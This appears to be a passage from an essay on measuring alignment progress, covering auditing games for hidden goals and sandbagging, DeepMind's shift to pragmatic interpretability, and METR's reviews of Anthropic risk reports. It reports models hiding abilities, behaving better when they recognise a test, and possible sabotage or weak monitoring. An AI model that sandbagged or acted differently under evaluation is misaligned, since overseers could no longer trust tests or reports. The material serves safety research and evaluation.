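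### Tests with a known answer

Auditing games offer a way to judge success without a full specification of good behaviour. One team plants a flaw in a model, and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. In a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others tried to discover it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a game in which investigators judged whether each of five models was hiding its abilities. They classified only one model correctly, and two once they could use more methods.

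A result like the second is disappointing but useful, because developers learn not to rely on a method just because it sounds convincing. Researchers can also repeat the game whenever a new kind of model appears. The main weakness is that a planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident in training. A method that finds the planted flaws in many games could still miss accidental ones, and more games with similar planted flaws would not reveal this.

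### The argument over interpretability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability had a dispute about ambition in 2025. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had been trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reported that Nanda now considered the most ambitious version of this goal "probably dead". The team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it would instead choose problems that matter for safety and measure progress on tasks with clear results.

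In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) drew on an example from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action when it noticed one. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern in the network's internal activity that went with noticing a test, and subtracted it while the model was running. The rate rose to about 8%. They did this without needing to understand the whole network. If a flagship project had defined success by the original tests, its team could have announced a perfect score.

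The DeepMind team also described its own mistake. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that try to split a network's activity into parts that people can interpret. The team measured how accurately those parts reproduced the original activity. The scores improved, but nobody knew what score would make the tools useful. The team learned more by testing predictions. It had predicted that a classifier built from these parts would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The team then gave the work a lower priority.

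Some readers thought the DeepMind team was giving up too much. One commented that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that large parts of AI safety no longer aimed to solve alignment. Another reader replied that the great majority of progress comes from small improvements, and that many researchers sincerely expect such improvements to reduce the risk substantially. The team conceded that curiosity-driven research might produce more of the biggest breakthroughs, and wanted part of the field to keep doing it.

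Both sides have a point, but the dispute is limited evidence about flagship projects because complete reverse-engineering, unlike CompCert, never had an agreed criterion for completion. Leroy could state the theorem he wanted to prove and measure the speed of the compiled code. The DeepMind team asks whether success on each proposed task would change its view of progress towards the larger goal. People proposing a flagship project could usefully ask the same question before spending any money.

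### What outside reviewers accept today

AI companies have begun to publish arguments about the safety of whole models. These arguments are alignment's closest equivalent to an end-to-end demonstration. In 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that two of its models would sabotage people's work. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* describes the report's reassuring conclusion as unsurprising, but welcomes the report as the first time a developer had made something like a safety case for a model. This suggests that a modest report can also set a precedent.

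Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is much more elaborate. Its argument about misalignment has eight main claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly, and that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. Anthropic claims only that its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist. No proof checker can combine claims like these, so reviewers have to judge each one and decide how strong a conclusion the whole argument supports.

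METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July. They agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

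Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as fairly lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

METR has had similar reservations about a separate risk, that AI might automate research and development dangerously fast. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written in November after METR had seen extensive private data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it said it was plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

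A safety argument that relies on a model's limited abilities gets weaker as models become more capable. A flagship project could reasonably aim to produce a safety case for a highly capable model that reviewers like METR accept because of the model's safeguards. That would be a real advance, but Anthropic and METR would first have to agree on what evidence would be enough.
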